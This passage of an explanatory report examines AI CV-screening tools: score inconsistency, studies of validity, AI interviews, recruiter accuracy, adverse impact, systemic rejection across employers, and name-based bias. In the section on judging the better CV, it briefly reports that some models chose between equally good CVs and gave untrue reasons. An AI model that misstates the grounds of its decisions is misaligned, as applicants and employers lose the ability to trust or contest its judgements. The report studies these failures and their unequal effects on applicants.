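| Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 | Varied by up to 0.44 |
| Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 | 4.57, apart from one 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% eight times, and two different scores | Both 55% and 78% |

Talenteria's scores also varied when the same CV went to the same listing ten times. Some variation is normal in software built on an LLM, which usually picks each word partly at random. An employer could reduce it by averaging several scores for each CV. Averaging four scores would halve the typical variation, at four times the cost.

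Privacy International next set Talenteria to reject applications that scored below 6 and to send those between 6 and 9 to interview. The legal officer's CV had earlier received scores on both sides of 6, so chance alone could decide whether it led to a rejection or an interview. The software also sorted some applications incorrectly. All the technologist's applications scored below 6, but it put only two in the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, and it left out others with the same score. It also left three of the legal officer's applications unsorted. Two had scored below 6 and should have gone to the reject folder, and the third had scored 7 and should have gone to interview. Most of these errors spared low-scoring applications from automatic rejection, but a recruiter who opened only the interview folder would have missed the application that scored 7.

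The technologist also failed a knockout question about coding languages, for which the expected answer was "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript". The technologist listed Rust, JS (JavaScript), C++, Python and SQL, along with AI tools such as Claude Code, which covered three of the five expected languages. Talenteria's software gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match". The stated reasons were that it lacked Java and C# and included languages that weren't on the list. An employer whose systems run on Java might fairly turn away someone who doesn't know it, but marking a programmer down for knowing extra languages is hard to defend.

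Both products gave the ChatGPT CVs higher scores than the staff's own, even though ChatGPT had left blanks in them. The technologist's CV had only a placeholder for the degree, subject and institution. Privacy International calls this pattern "AI favouritism". But the staff's own CVs were bare-bones, while ChatGPT had built its versions from the advertisement, so the test can't show whether the higher scores came from the AI prose or just from words that matched the advertisement.

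Talenteria gave the second explanation in its reply, saying that a heavily tailored CV "may appear more aligned because it contains more matching terms and phrases". This clears the company of deliberately favouring AI, but it is an awkward defence of the scores, because it means that a CV listing no degree beat one listing a real degree by repeating more of the advertisement.

Another of the group's complaints is weaker. When the group added a requirement on Manatal for any one of six languages, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, even though the CV didn't list any languages. But English was one of the six, and the software may have counted it because the CV was written in English.

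Talenteria also said that since the test it had replaced its GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models, that its software now draws more specific criteria from each job description, and that recruiters can override a score. It said that knockout questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence, and that few customers use them. It accepted that scores may vary somewhat, but said that qualified recruiters can also judge the same CV differently. Manatal did not reply, but its website described its AI features as a beta version.

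Privacy International used free trials, without the guidance that Talenteria says customers typically receive. That guidance might have prevented the badly chosen knockout question, but it seems unlikely to have stopped one CV from getting a range of scores. The test covered only two people, two jobs and two products, and the current versions may be more consistent. It also measured only the consistency of the scores. Nobody established how well either researcher suited the job, so a score of 2 for the technologist may have been about right.

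### Whether LLMs recognise the better CV

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested validity with pairs of invented CVs in which one was clearly better. To make each pair, they took a CV that met all of a job's requirements and either removed one, two or three required qualifications or added the same number of preferred ones. They then asked nine LLMs to pick the better CV in each pair, or neither. The table shows how often five of the LLMs were right. It gives ranges because two different LLMs wrote the CVs.

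| Model | CVs differ by one qualification | CVs differ by three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose between the two CVs, and 7% were choices of the weaker one. If a refusal sends both CVs to a recruiter, it takes some of the recruiter's time but doesn't wrongly reject anyone. However, many real systems must rank one applicant above the other.

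The researchers also tested the models on real CVs that people had posted on Reddit, with the names removed. Their accuracy fell by nine points on average, though Claude Sonnet 4 still chose correctly 92% of the time. When two CVs were equally good, some models picked one anyway and gave an untrue reason, such as better formatting.

A model should screen applicants only if it can tell which CV lists more of the required skills, but one that passes this test may still be poor at predicting who would do the job well. The best models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

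An employer also has to choose what kind of verdict to ask the model for. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared several kinds from four LLMs on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. Scores out of 100 generally followed changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When they asked the same model to shortlist or reject the CV, it shortlisted every version every time.

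This favours using scores with a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own passes from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others. A firm that kept a threshold of 65 while its vendor switched models could reject quite different people without having changed its criteria. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and some versions include new models.

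The order of the CVs also affected which one an LLM chose when comparing them side by side. All four models were more likely to choose the stronger CV when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first.

Layout and wording can also affect scores. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and rewrote each CV in four ways without changing the facts. One version was wordier, one used paragraphs instead of bullet points, one had an AI-style polish, and one imitated the garbled text produced when software misreads a file. The most accurate of six small LLMs gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs, but changing the presentation altered the result of 29.6% of its comparisons. Chen and Xiao call these changes reversals, though they include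 changes from a tie to a narrow win.

The researchers also tested a keyword-matching program. Changing the presentation altered only 4% of the program's comparisons, but the program scored the stronger candidate higher just 49% of the time. It was much more consistent than the LLMs but much less accurate than the best of them. The researchers had deliberately kept many of the important phrases when rewriting the CVs, which made it easy for a keyword program to be consistent. The LLMs were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so products built on leading models may be less sensitive to presentation.

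More capable models still disagree with one another. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs. An applicant's result can therefore depend on which model the vendor uses.

Evidence from real hiring is scarcer and shows weaker results. For a Stanford project, Sood collected 1,594 pairs of CVs and startup jobs and tested how well different methods predicted which candidates would advance to an interview. Keyword methods did little better than chance. Given one candidate who advanced and one who didn't, the best LLM method ranked the first higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recruiters had already screened these candidates, which made them harder to tell apart.

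Recruiters decide who advances to an interview, so predicting their decisions isn't the same as predicting good work. *Decision Traces* (2026) goes further by linking the CVs of insurance agents to their later performance. Agents whose CVs contained the keywords that tracking systems treat as signs of experience tended to perform worse. If the same were true of payroll clerks, the building firm would do better to ignore those keywords. But the study covers only one occupation, and selling insurance may depend unusually heavily on qualities that don't appear in a CV.

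### Better shortlists from AI interviews

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested whether recruiters choose better candidates when they have a report from an AI interview as well as a CV. They ran two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that makes the AI interviewer and employs two of the paper's four authors. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and an LLM then rates the applicant's skills.

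In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs all completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between two sets of recruiters. One set saw each applicant's CV and a keyword-based match score, and the other also saw the AI interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which set had chosen them. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5).

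The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. The researchers invited a randomly chosen three-quarters of them to an AI interview, while the rest went straight to recruiters. Each group was narrowed to a shortlist of 35. In the final interviews, 19 of the 35 from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the other group, a difference of 20.0 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8.

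The standard errors are large because so few people reached the final interview. As a rule of thumb, the true effect will be within two standard errors of the estimate about 19 times in 20. That range is roughly 1 to 34 points for the first experiment and minus 3 to 43 for the second. The second range includes zero, so that result could be due to chance. Adjusting for differences between the applicants raised the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points and made both statistically significant. The reports probably helped, but the true benefit could be much smaller than 20 points.

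The results count against screening based on CVs alone. In the first experiment, candidates chosen with the AI report had lower CV match scores, by about 5.6 points out of 100, but higher skill ratings. In the second, the AI rated 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their CV. An independent developer who checked a sample of the ratings agreed with 96% of them. A match score counts the skills listed on a CV without testing them, so it can rank an honest applicant below someone who exaggerates.

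The AI interview also had a serious drawback, because 75% of those invited (19,133 people) didn't complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist them, but in practice ignored them. The people who dropped out don't seem to have been less able than those who finished. After the researchers controlled for CV score, experience and similar facts, an applicant's predicted chance of passing the AI interview had no clear link with whether they completed it.

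Suppose the same thing happened to the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example. If suitable applicants dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, only 12 or 13 of the 50 would remain. The employer would have a better shortlist but would lose 37 or 38 suitable applicants, compared with the ten whom the screening software wrongly rejected. An employer with one job to fill might reasonably accept that. The loss falls on the applicants, who also do most of the extra work. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours in AI interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

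Both experiments concern junior technical jobs, where the researchers expect AI interviews to help most. Neither experiment has data on how well the people hired did their work. AI interviews also led to more offers in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, where people did start the jobs.

### The warning at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that a team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, had warned job candidates in a document of a "non-trivial probability" that the company's system would wrongly reject their CV or be slow to pass it on (*Google’s AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable*, 2026). The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on reducing the risks of advanced AI, asked candidates to fill in a separate form, which would guarantee that a person on the team saw their application. Google sells AI tools to other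 companies for evaluating CVs, among other tasks.

A Google spokesperson denied that its systems wrongly filter out applicants and said the form was a way "to go past the recruiter review". If that is right, the team may have distrusted Google's recruiters as much as its software. Bloomberg describes the risk as automatic rejection by AI, but the passages it quotes mention only an "applications system".

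The team gave no figures, so the episode doesn't show how often Google wrongly rejects people. But specialists who know others in their field are well placed to notice when a good candidate applies and never reaches them, which is one of the few ways an employer can discover a wrongful rejection. The remedy was also unfair, because readers of the document were asked not to share it widely, so people with contacts were the most likely to hear about the form.

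### How recruiters compare

Imperfect software can still be an improvement, because recruiters are also poor at judging CVs. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, paid 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' CVs each. The engineers had all done practice interviews on interviewing.io, the company Lerner runs, so the researchers could compare the recruiters' judgments with the interview results. The recruiters were right about whom to interview 55% of the time. Engineers they gave almost no chance of passing a technical interview passed 47% of the time, and those they considered nearly certain to pass did so 64% of the time.

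The recruiters didn't agree with one another much either. When two of them judged the same CV, they reached the same decision 64% of the time. Recruiters recommended 62% of candidates, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 53% of the time. The median time spent on a CV was 31 seconds. Judgements that took longer than 45 seconds tended to be more accurate, which supports the complaint that overloaded recruiters make more mistakes.

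Lerner and Bergman also trained two simple statistical models on a few facts about each engineer, such as years of experience and whether they had worked for a top firm. Both predicted the results of the practice interviews better than the recruiters did. But the models also used each candidate's race and gender, which an employer could hardly do without inviting a discrimination claim. And practice interviews, like real ones, are only a rough guide to job performance.

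HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* covers Kickresume's study of only six recruiters. Kickresume sells CV-writing tools. The recruiters judged whether CVs matched job advertisements. They saw some CVs twice without knowing it, and sometimes reached different conclusions about the same CV. Kickresume also gave all six the same 100 pairs of CVs and advertisements. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An AI matching tool scored 0.45. On the same scale, Lerner and Bergman's recruiters would score about 0.24.

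LLMs can be much more consistent than people without being more correct. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two candidates for each of ten jobs. The LLM's choices were consistent, while the recruiters' looked close to random. A mixture of about 89% random choices and 11% LLM-like choices best matched the recruiters' results.

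The researchers had deliberately paired candidates with similar education, experience and age, so choosing between them at random was often reasonable. The candidates differed mainly in gender, sexual orientation or whether they came from Venezuela, so an LLM that chooses consistently between equally qualified people may be consistently favouring one group. Abril and colleagues measured how closely each recruiter matched the LLM's typical choices, and they caution that those choices aren't a standard of fairness.

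A shortage of time can matter more than poor judgement. Suppose a recruiter with flawless judgement has time to read only 200 of the 1,000 applications. If they are in no particular order, the recruiter will find about 10 of the 50 suitable people. Software that wrongly rejects 10 of the 50 is clearly better for suitable applicants as a group, provided that someone then reads all 135 applications it forwards. The same software could easily be worse than a careful recruiter who reads all 1,000.

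Better evidence may come from *AI Integration in Hiring*, a registered trial that runs from July 2026 to May 2027. It will compare human and AI CV scores, then track how the successful candidates perform at work. Counting wrongful rejections directly would also require an employer to hire some applicants whom the software scored too low to interview, and see how they did.

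## Unequal and repeated rejection: discrimination and shared software

An overall error rate doesn't show who the errors affect. The software in the earlier example wrongly rejected 10 of 50 suitable applicants. Those ten could be a cross-section of the 50, or they could all be women. If many employers use the same software, it could also reject the same ten people at every one of them.

### Intention and effect

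Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age. The building firm would discriminate intentionally if it set its software to mark down women. Adverse impact occurs when one group is selected at a substantially lower rate than the group with the highest rate, whatever the employer intended. If the firm awards points for experience in construction, where most workers are men, women may pass at a lower rate than men even though nobody at the firm considered applicants' sex.

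US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it (Code of Federal Regulations, *29 CFR 1607.3*, 2016). The building firm might try to justify its procedure by showing that clerks who know the trade run its payroll better.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also gives a rule of thumb for how large a difference matters, known as the four-fifths rule:

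impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. But small numbers can produce a low ratio by luck. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.6, yet two more passes for women would have made the groups equal. A significance test shows whether chance could easily explain the difference:

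z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the software treated the groups alike, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For the ten men and ten women, z is 0.9, so the difference in their selection rates doesn't prove that the software treated them differently.

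The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, that the guidelines containing the rule were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the US government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action on rescinding them in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that the opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act and that applicants can still sue over adverse impact. The rule's arithmetic is as useful as before for checking how software treats different groups.

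### How pooling hides a problem

Suppose one vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 82 of 200 | 0.91 | 0.8 |

Job 1 shows adverse impact against Black applicants on both tests. In job 2 the software selects White applicants less often, though this could be due to chance. Pooling the jobs gives selection rates of 45% and 41%, so the vendor can truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.91. But a Black applicant rejected for job 1 gains nothing when the software selects other Black applicants at a higher rate for job 2.

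### Four million applications

Something similar happened at pymetrics, the vendor that judged applicants by computer games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that the company's software scored between December 2018 and December 2022. They came from about 3.4 million people applying for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

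Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, used as examples of success, from those of random profiles in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. About 58% of applications passed. Employers made the final decisions, but because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, the researchers treat applicants who were not recommended as rejected.

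The games didn't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier. An earlier study, which the company paid for, found that during training pymetrics had constrained all seven of the models examined to avoid adverse impact. But the people who later apply may differ from those in the training data, so a model can pass a check in development and still produce unequal results in use.

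Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had published similarly reassuring pooled figures. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately.

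| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Running 772 tests will produce some false alarms by chance, so the researchers used a stricter standard that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions it flags. Without that correction, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82.

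The 10.6% is a share of the positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. The share also varied by occupation, with adverse impact against Black applicants in 3.1% of sales positions, for example, and 16.7% of computing and mathematical ones. The flagged positions drew disproportionately many applications, perhaps partly because a difference is easier to detect when more people apply. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

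*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' summary of their paper, overstates one result. It reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the AI discriminated against their group. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position where the AI had an adverse impact on their group. Many of these applicants still got a recommendation, and adverse impact doesn't by itself prove discrimination.

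The missing data are a bigger problem, because about 60% of applicants gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions, since they had to leave out those where too few applicants stated their race. But if applicants who state their race perform differently in the games from those who don't, the ratios could be wrong in either direction. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so for them the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

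The study also doesn't show that software reading CVs has the same effect. Games measure different things from CVs, and the data end in 2022, before most employers could have used an LLM. The records include recommendations but not who was hired or how well anyone would have done the job, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a fairer classifier would have served the employers equally well.

The finding about pooling doesn't depend on any of this, and it matters for audits of hiring software. New York City requires such audits, and its official guidance appears to let vendors merge data from different employers and jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be "an example of best practice". She advises employers to check who is screened out of each position, ideally by letting a random group of applicants past the software and seeing how they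 fare.

### Rejected everywhere

Systemic rejection occurs when an applicant is rejected from every job they apply for and the same vendor's software screens all the applications. In the pymetrics data, it happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. The study can't show a pattern for the 84% of applicants who applied only once.

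Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied even if employers decided independently. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, independent decisions would reject 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, from all three. Bommasani and colleagues made this calculation for the positions each person had applied for and averaged the results to get an independence baseline. Actual systemic rejection was above this baseline for every number of applications. The software rejected 41.8% of applications overall. Applying that rate to every position gives a rough baseline of about 3% of people rejected from all of four positions and 0.02% from all of ten.

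In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so anyone it rejected at one company would also be rejected at the others, but few applicants were screened by the same model twice. A more common cause of repeated rejection was probably that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would be judged on those results by every pymetrics client they applied to for most of a year, and models that gave the games similar weights would score them similarly.

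To test whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with models for jobs they hadn't applied for. They got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person received at least 52 recommendations, though a recommendation only got the applicant as far as a recruiter. Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also limited each person to a more plausible set. It then took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

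An excess over the baseline shows that the decisions were related, but not that the software was at fault. Ten good recruiters working independently would all reject an applicant who couldn't do the work. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere could have done the work.

The researchers compared their results with an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected by every company matched the rate expected if the companies decided independently. The researchers infer that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But the economists designed their invented CVs to be equally appealing,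 which weakens the comparison. With no clearly weak applicants, the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. A better test would follow real applicants of known ability through employers that use different vendors.

### When only the name changes

To test whether applicants' names affect an LLM's hiring decisions, researchers give it two applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races or sexes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. They invented four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, 24,024 pairs in all, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

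The table gives the difference in the rate of "yes" answers for six of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White names or men, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black names or women.

| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
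| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour White names or men. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine had gaps small enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women.

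Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected, then brought the models closer to neutral. The gap in OpenAI's models fits this pattern, going from +2.12 points to −0.61 and then becoming too small to distinguish from zero. But one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. Gao and colleagues also point out that favouring Black or female candidates violates equal treatment just as favouring White men does.

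An average gap can hide how often the name decides the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, so one candidate in each of these pairs would have done better with a different name. The figures imply that only the Black-named candidate got a "yes" in about 2,180 of them, and only the White-named candidate in about 1,460. The reported three-point gap is the difference between these two counts as a share of all pairs.

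### Summaries that change with the name

Some recruiters read an LLM's summary instead of the CV. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs write nearly a million summaries of invented CVs. Each CV appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. Every summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth that judged how well that experience suited the job.

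The factual sentences changed little with the name, but the evaluations sometimes changed a lot. One applicant for a chief executive job had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name. Under a Black man's name, the same applicant's strengths included "staff management" and "fiscal accountability", which sounds more like a description of someone who has already done the job.

The researchers then had two LLMs rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often an applicant's ratings differed by two or more points across the eight names. Google's Gemma generated the summaries in this test.

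| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini's ratings | Gemma's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the models rated CVs directly, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, the differences between groups became negligible, but individual ratings grew less stable. With a threshold of 6, changing the name moved an applicant across it in 9% to 10% of comparisons when the models read only the sentence, compared with 3% to 6% when they read the CV. An audit that compared only group averages would have found the disparity in the CV ratings but missed the instability in the ratings based on the evaluative sentence.

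Much of this instability had little to do with names. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the models twice with the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in the evaluation, rerunning the model with the same name did too. The new name mostly changed evaluations that were already unstable. This suggests that employers could run the software twice as a precaution and send any application whose result changes to a person. They wouldn't need to know anyone's race to do it.

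The summaries and ratings all came from older or small models, and no recruiters took part. The whole summary was also far more stable than the evaluative sentence alone, so an employer that shows recruiters the facts along with the evaluation may avoid most of the extra instability.

### Ten models and one rival

If every LLM had different prejudices, an applicant rated poorly by one employer's model might do better with another's. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested this possibility on ten LLMs from different developers. They compared each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers.

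The models chose between two invented candidates for vacancies in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest that the person was Black or White, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. Most models tended to prefer Black, female and younger candidates, and the preference for younger candidates was the most consistent. Among post-trained models, appearing older reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training increased the age penalty in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average.

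The lawsuit against the software company Workday also includes a claim of age discrimination. But the experiment may exaggerate such discrimination, because changing only the graduation year gives an older candidate the same work history as a younger one. A model might score the older candidate lower for apparently slow progress rather than for age itself.

Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, with 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of the overall increase seems to have occurred because post-trained models were better at matching qualifications to the vacancy and so agreed more often about who was stronger. That improvement does not justify the difference between age groups.

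All ten models compared each candidate with the same single rival, and one of the two had to lose. A real applicant who loses to a strong rival at one firm will meet different rivals at the next, so the 17.3% doesn't mean that a sixth of job seekers would never get an interview. Under this definition of exclusion, ten models that always agreed would exclude about half of all candidates, and ten that each chose at random would exclude about 1%. The experiment is better evidence of a shared preference for younger candidates among LLMs than of how many people they would shut out.

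### Why the audits disagree

Bone and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which LLMs discriminated against women and some in which LLMs favored them. Both sets of findings can be right for the models tested. The bias in OpenAI's models reversed within 14 months, so an audit of last year's version may be no use for judging the one an employer uses now.

The bias an audit detects also depends on the task. If a model answers "yes" or "no" about one candidate at a time, it can pass both members of a pair, which hides a slight preference for one of them. If it has to choose between them, that preference may decide the result. Abril and colleagues' experiment in Ecuador, described earlier, required such choices. Employers also require them when they rank applicants or pick a fixed number for interview, so a yes-or-no audit could understate the bias their applicants face.

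Many audits are also too small. Suppose a model passes about half of all applicants and favours one group by two percentage points. Researchers comparing separate groups would need about 4,800 applications from each for a gap of that size to reach statistical significance. Matching the CVs in pairs reduces the number needed, but an audit with a few hundred applications can easily miss the gap or find one in the wrong direction.

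Name-swapping and the four-fifths rule also measure different things. Suppose the building firm's software deducts points for career breaks, which women take more often than men. Researchers who put a man's name and a woman's name on the same CV would find no difference, because both versions contain the same break, but among the firm's real applicants, women would fail more often than men. Conversely, software that name-swapping shows to prefer men's names could still pass the four-fifths rule if it selected 50% of men and 48% of women, an impact ratio of 0.96.

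For the same reason, deleting names before screening is only a partial remedy. It would have fixed the problem that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, but not the adverse impact at pymetrics, whose classifiers were not given names. An employer that wants to know how its software affects applicants has to test the version it uses, for the job it is filling, on a pool similar to its real applicants.

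### Whether shared software wrongs people without group bias

Kathleen Creel, one of the pymetrics researchers, and Deborah Hellman have argued that even software that rejects the same share of every group can wrong people if it arbitrarily shuts the same individuals out everywhere. Nghiem and colleagues cite this argument and add that the usual tests for adverse impact would miss the harm. An applicant might fail because of an odd layout or an unlucky phrase, and no discrimination law prohibits rejection on those grounds.

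Sharing software might matter because it can concentrate wrongful rejections on the same people. Suppose 100 suitable people all apply to the same ten firms, and each firm wrongly rejects 20% of them, making 200 wrongful rejections in total. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, each person receives two wrongful rejections on average and has a one in ten million chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten. If the firms share one program that always gives the same result for the same person, all ten reject the same 20 people and none rejects the other 80.

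Concentrating the mistakes does more harm than spreading them, even though average accuracy is the same. The 20 get no interviews instead of eight, while the other 80 get ten instead of eight. A first interview is worth far more to a job seeker than a tenth. Bommasani and colleagues point out that long unemployment also does lasting damage, because employers become less likely to interview someone who has been out of work for a long time.

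Shared software may hurt employers too. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in theory that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before. The firms end up competing for the same few people and overlooking the same good candidates.

The argument depends on the rejections being mistaken or arbitrary. If an applicant for a surgeon's post has no medical licence, every hospital should reject them, and nobody has grounds for complaint if the hospitals all use the same program to check. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that many of the people a vendor's software rejects everywhere could have done the jobs, not just a count of those people. The pymetrics study could not provide that evidence.

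The choice is harder if the shared program makes fewer mistakes. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants instead of 20%. The ten firms would make 50 wrongful rejections rather than 200, but five people would be rejected by all ten, where previously almost nobody was. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer the program, but someone who thinks every qualified person should get a real chance somewhere might reject it, or accept it only if those five people had another way in, such as a person who would read their applications or an employer that interviewed some low scorers at random.

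Real software is less uniform than the program in this example. Every applicant in the pymetrics simulation was accepted by some of the models, and the *AutoScreen-FW* study found that three LLMs disagreed about 39% of CVs. However, employers that buy from different vendors may still make many of the same mistakes if the vendors build their products on the same LLM. Applicants can't tell which employers share a model, so they can't spread their applications across different ones.

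### Whether recruiters are any fairer

Employers can reply, with good evidence, that recruiters discriminate too. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues put the callback gap in the larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 1.6 percentage points, after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

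The earlier result corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. In the later one, callback rates were between 23% and 25%, so the ratio was on average at least 0.92, which passes easily. A company can satisfy the rule and still discriminate in a way that a careful experiment will detect.

On this evidence, replacing a typical recruiter with a recent LLM might help Black applicants, though GPT-3.5-turbo probably would not have. Older applicants could well be worse off. Few employers choose strictly between a recruiter and software, since a person usually decides after seeing the software's recommendation. Research on this combination is divided. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another study in which people who saw such recommendations discriminated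 more than people who decided alone.

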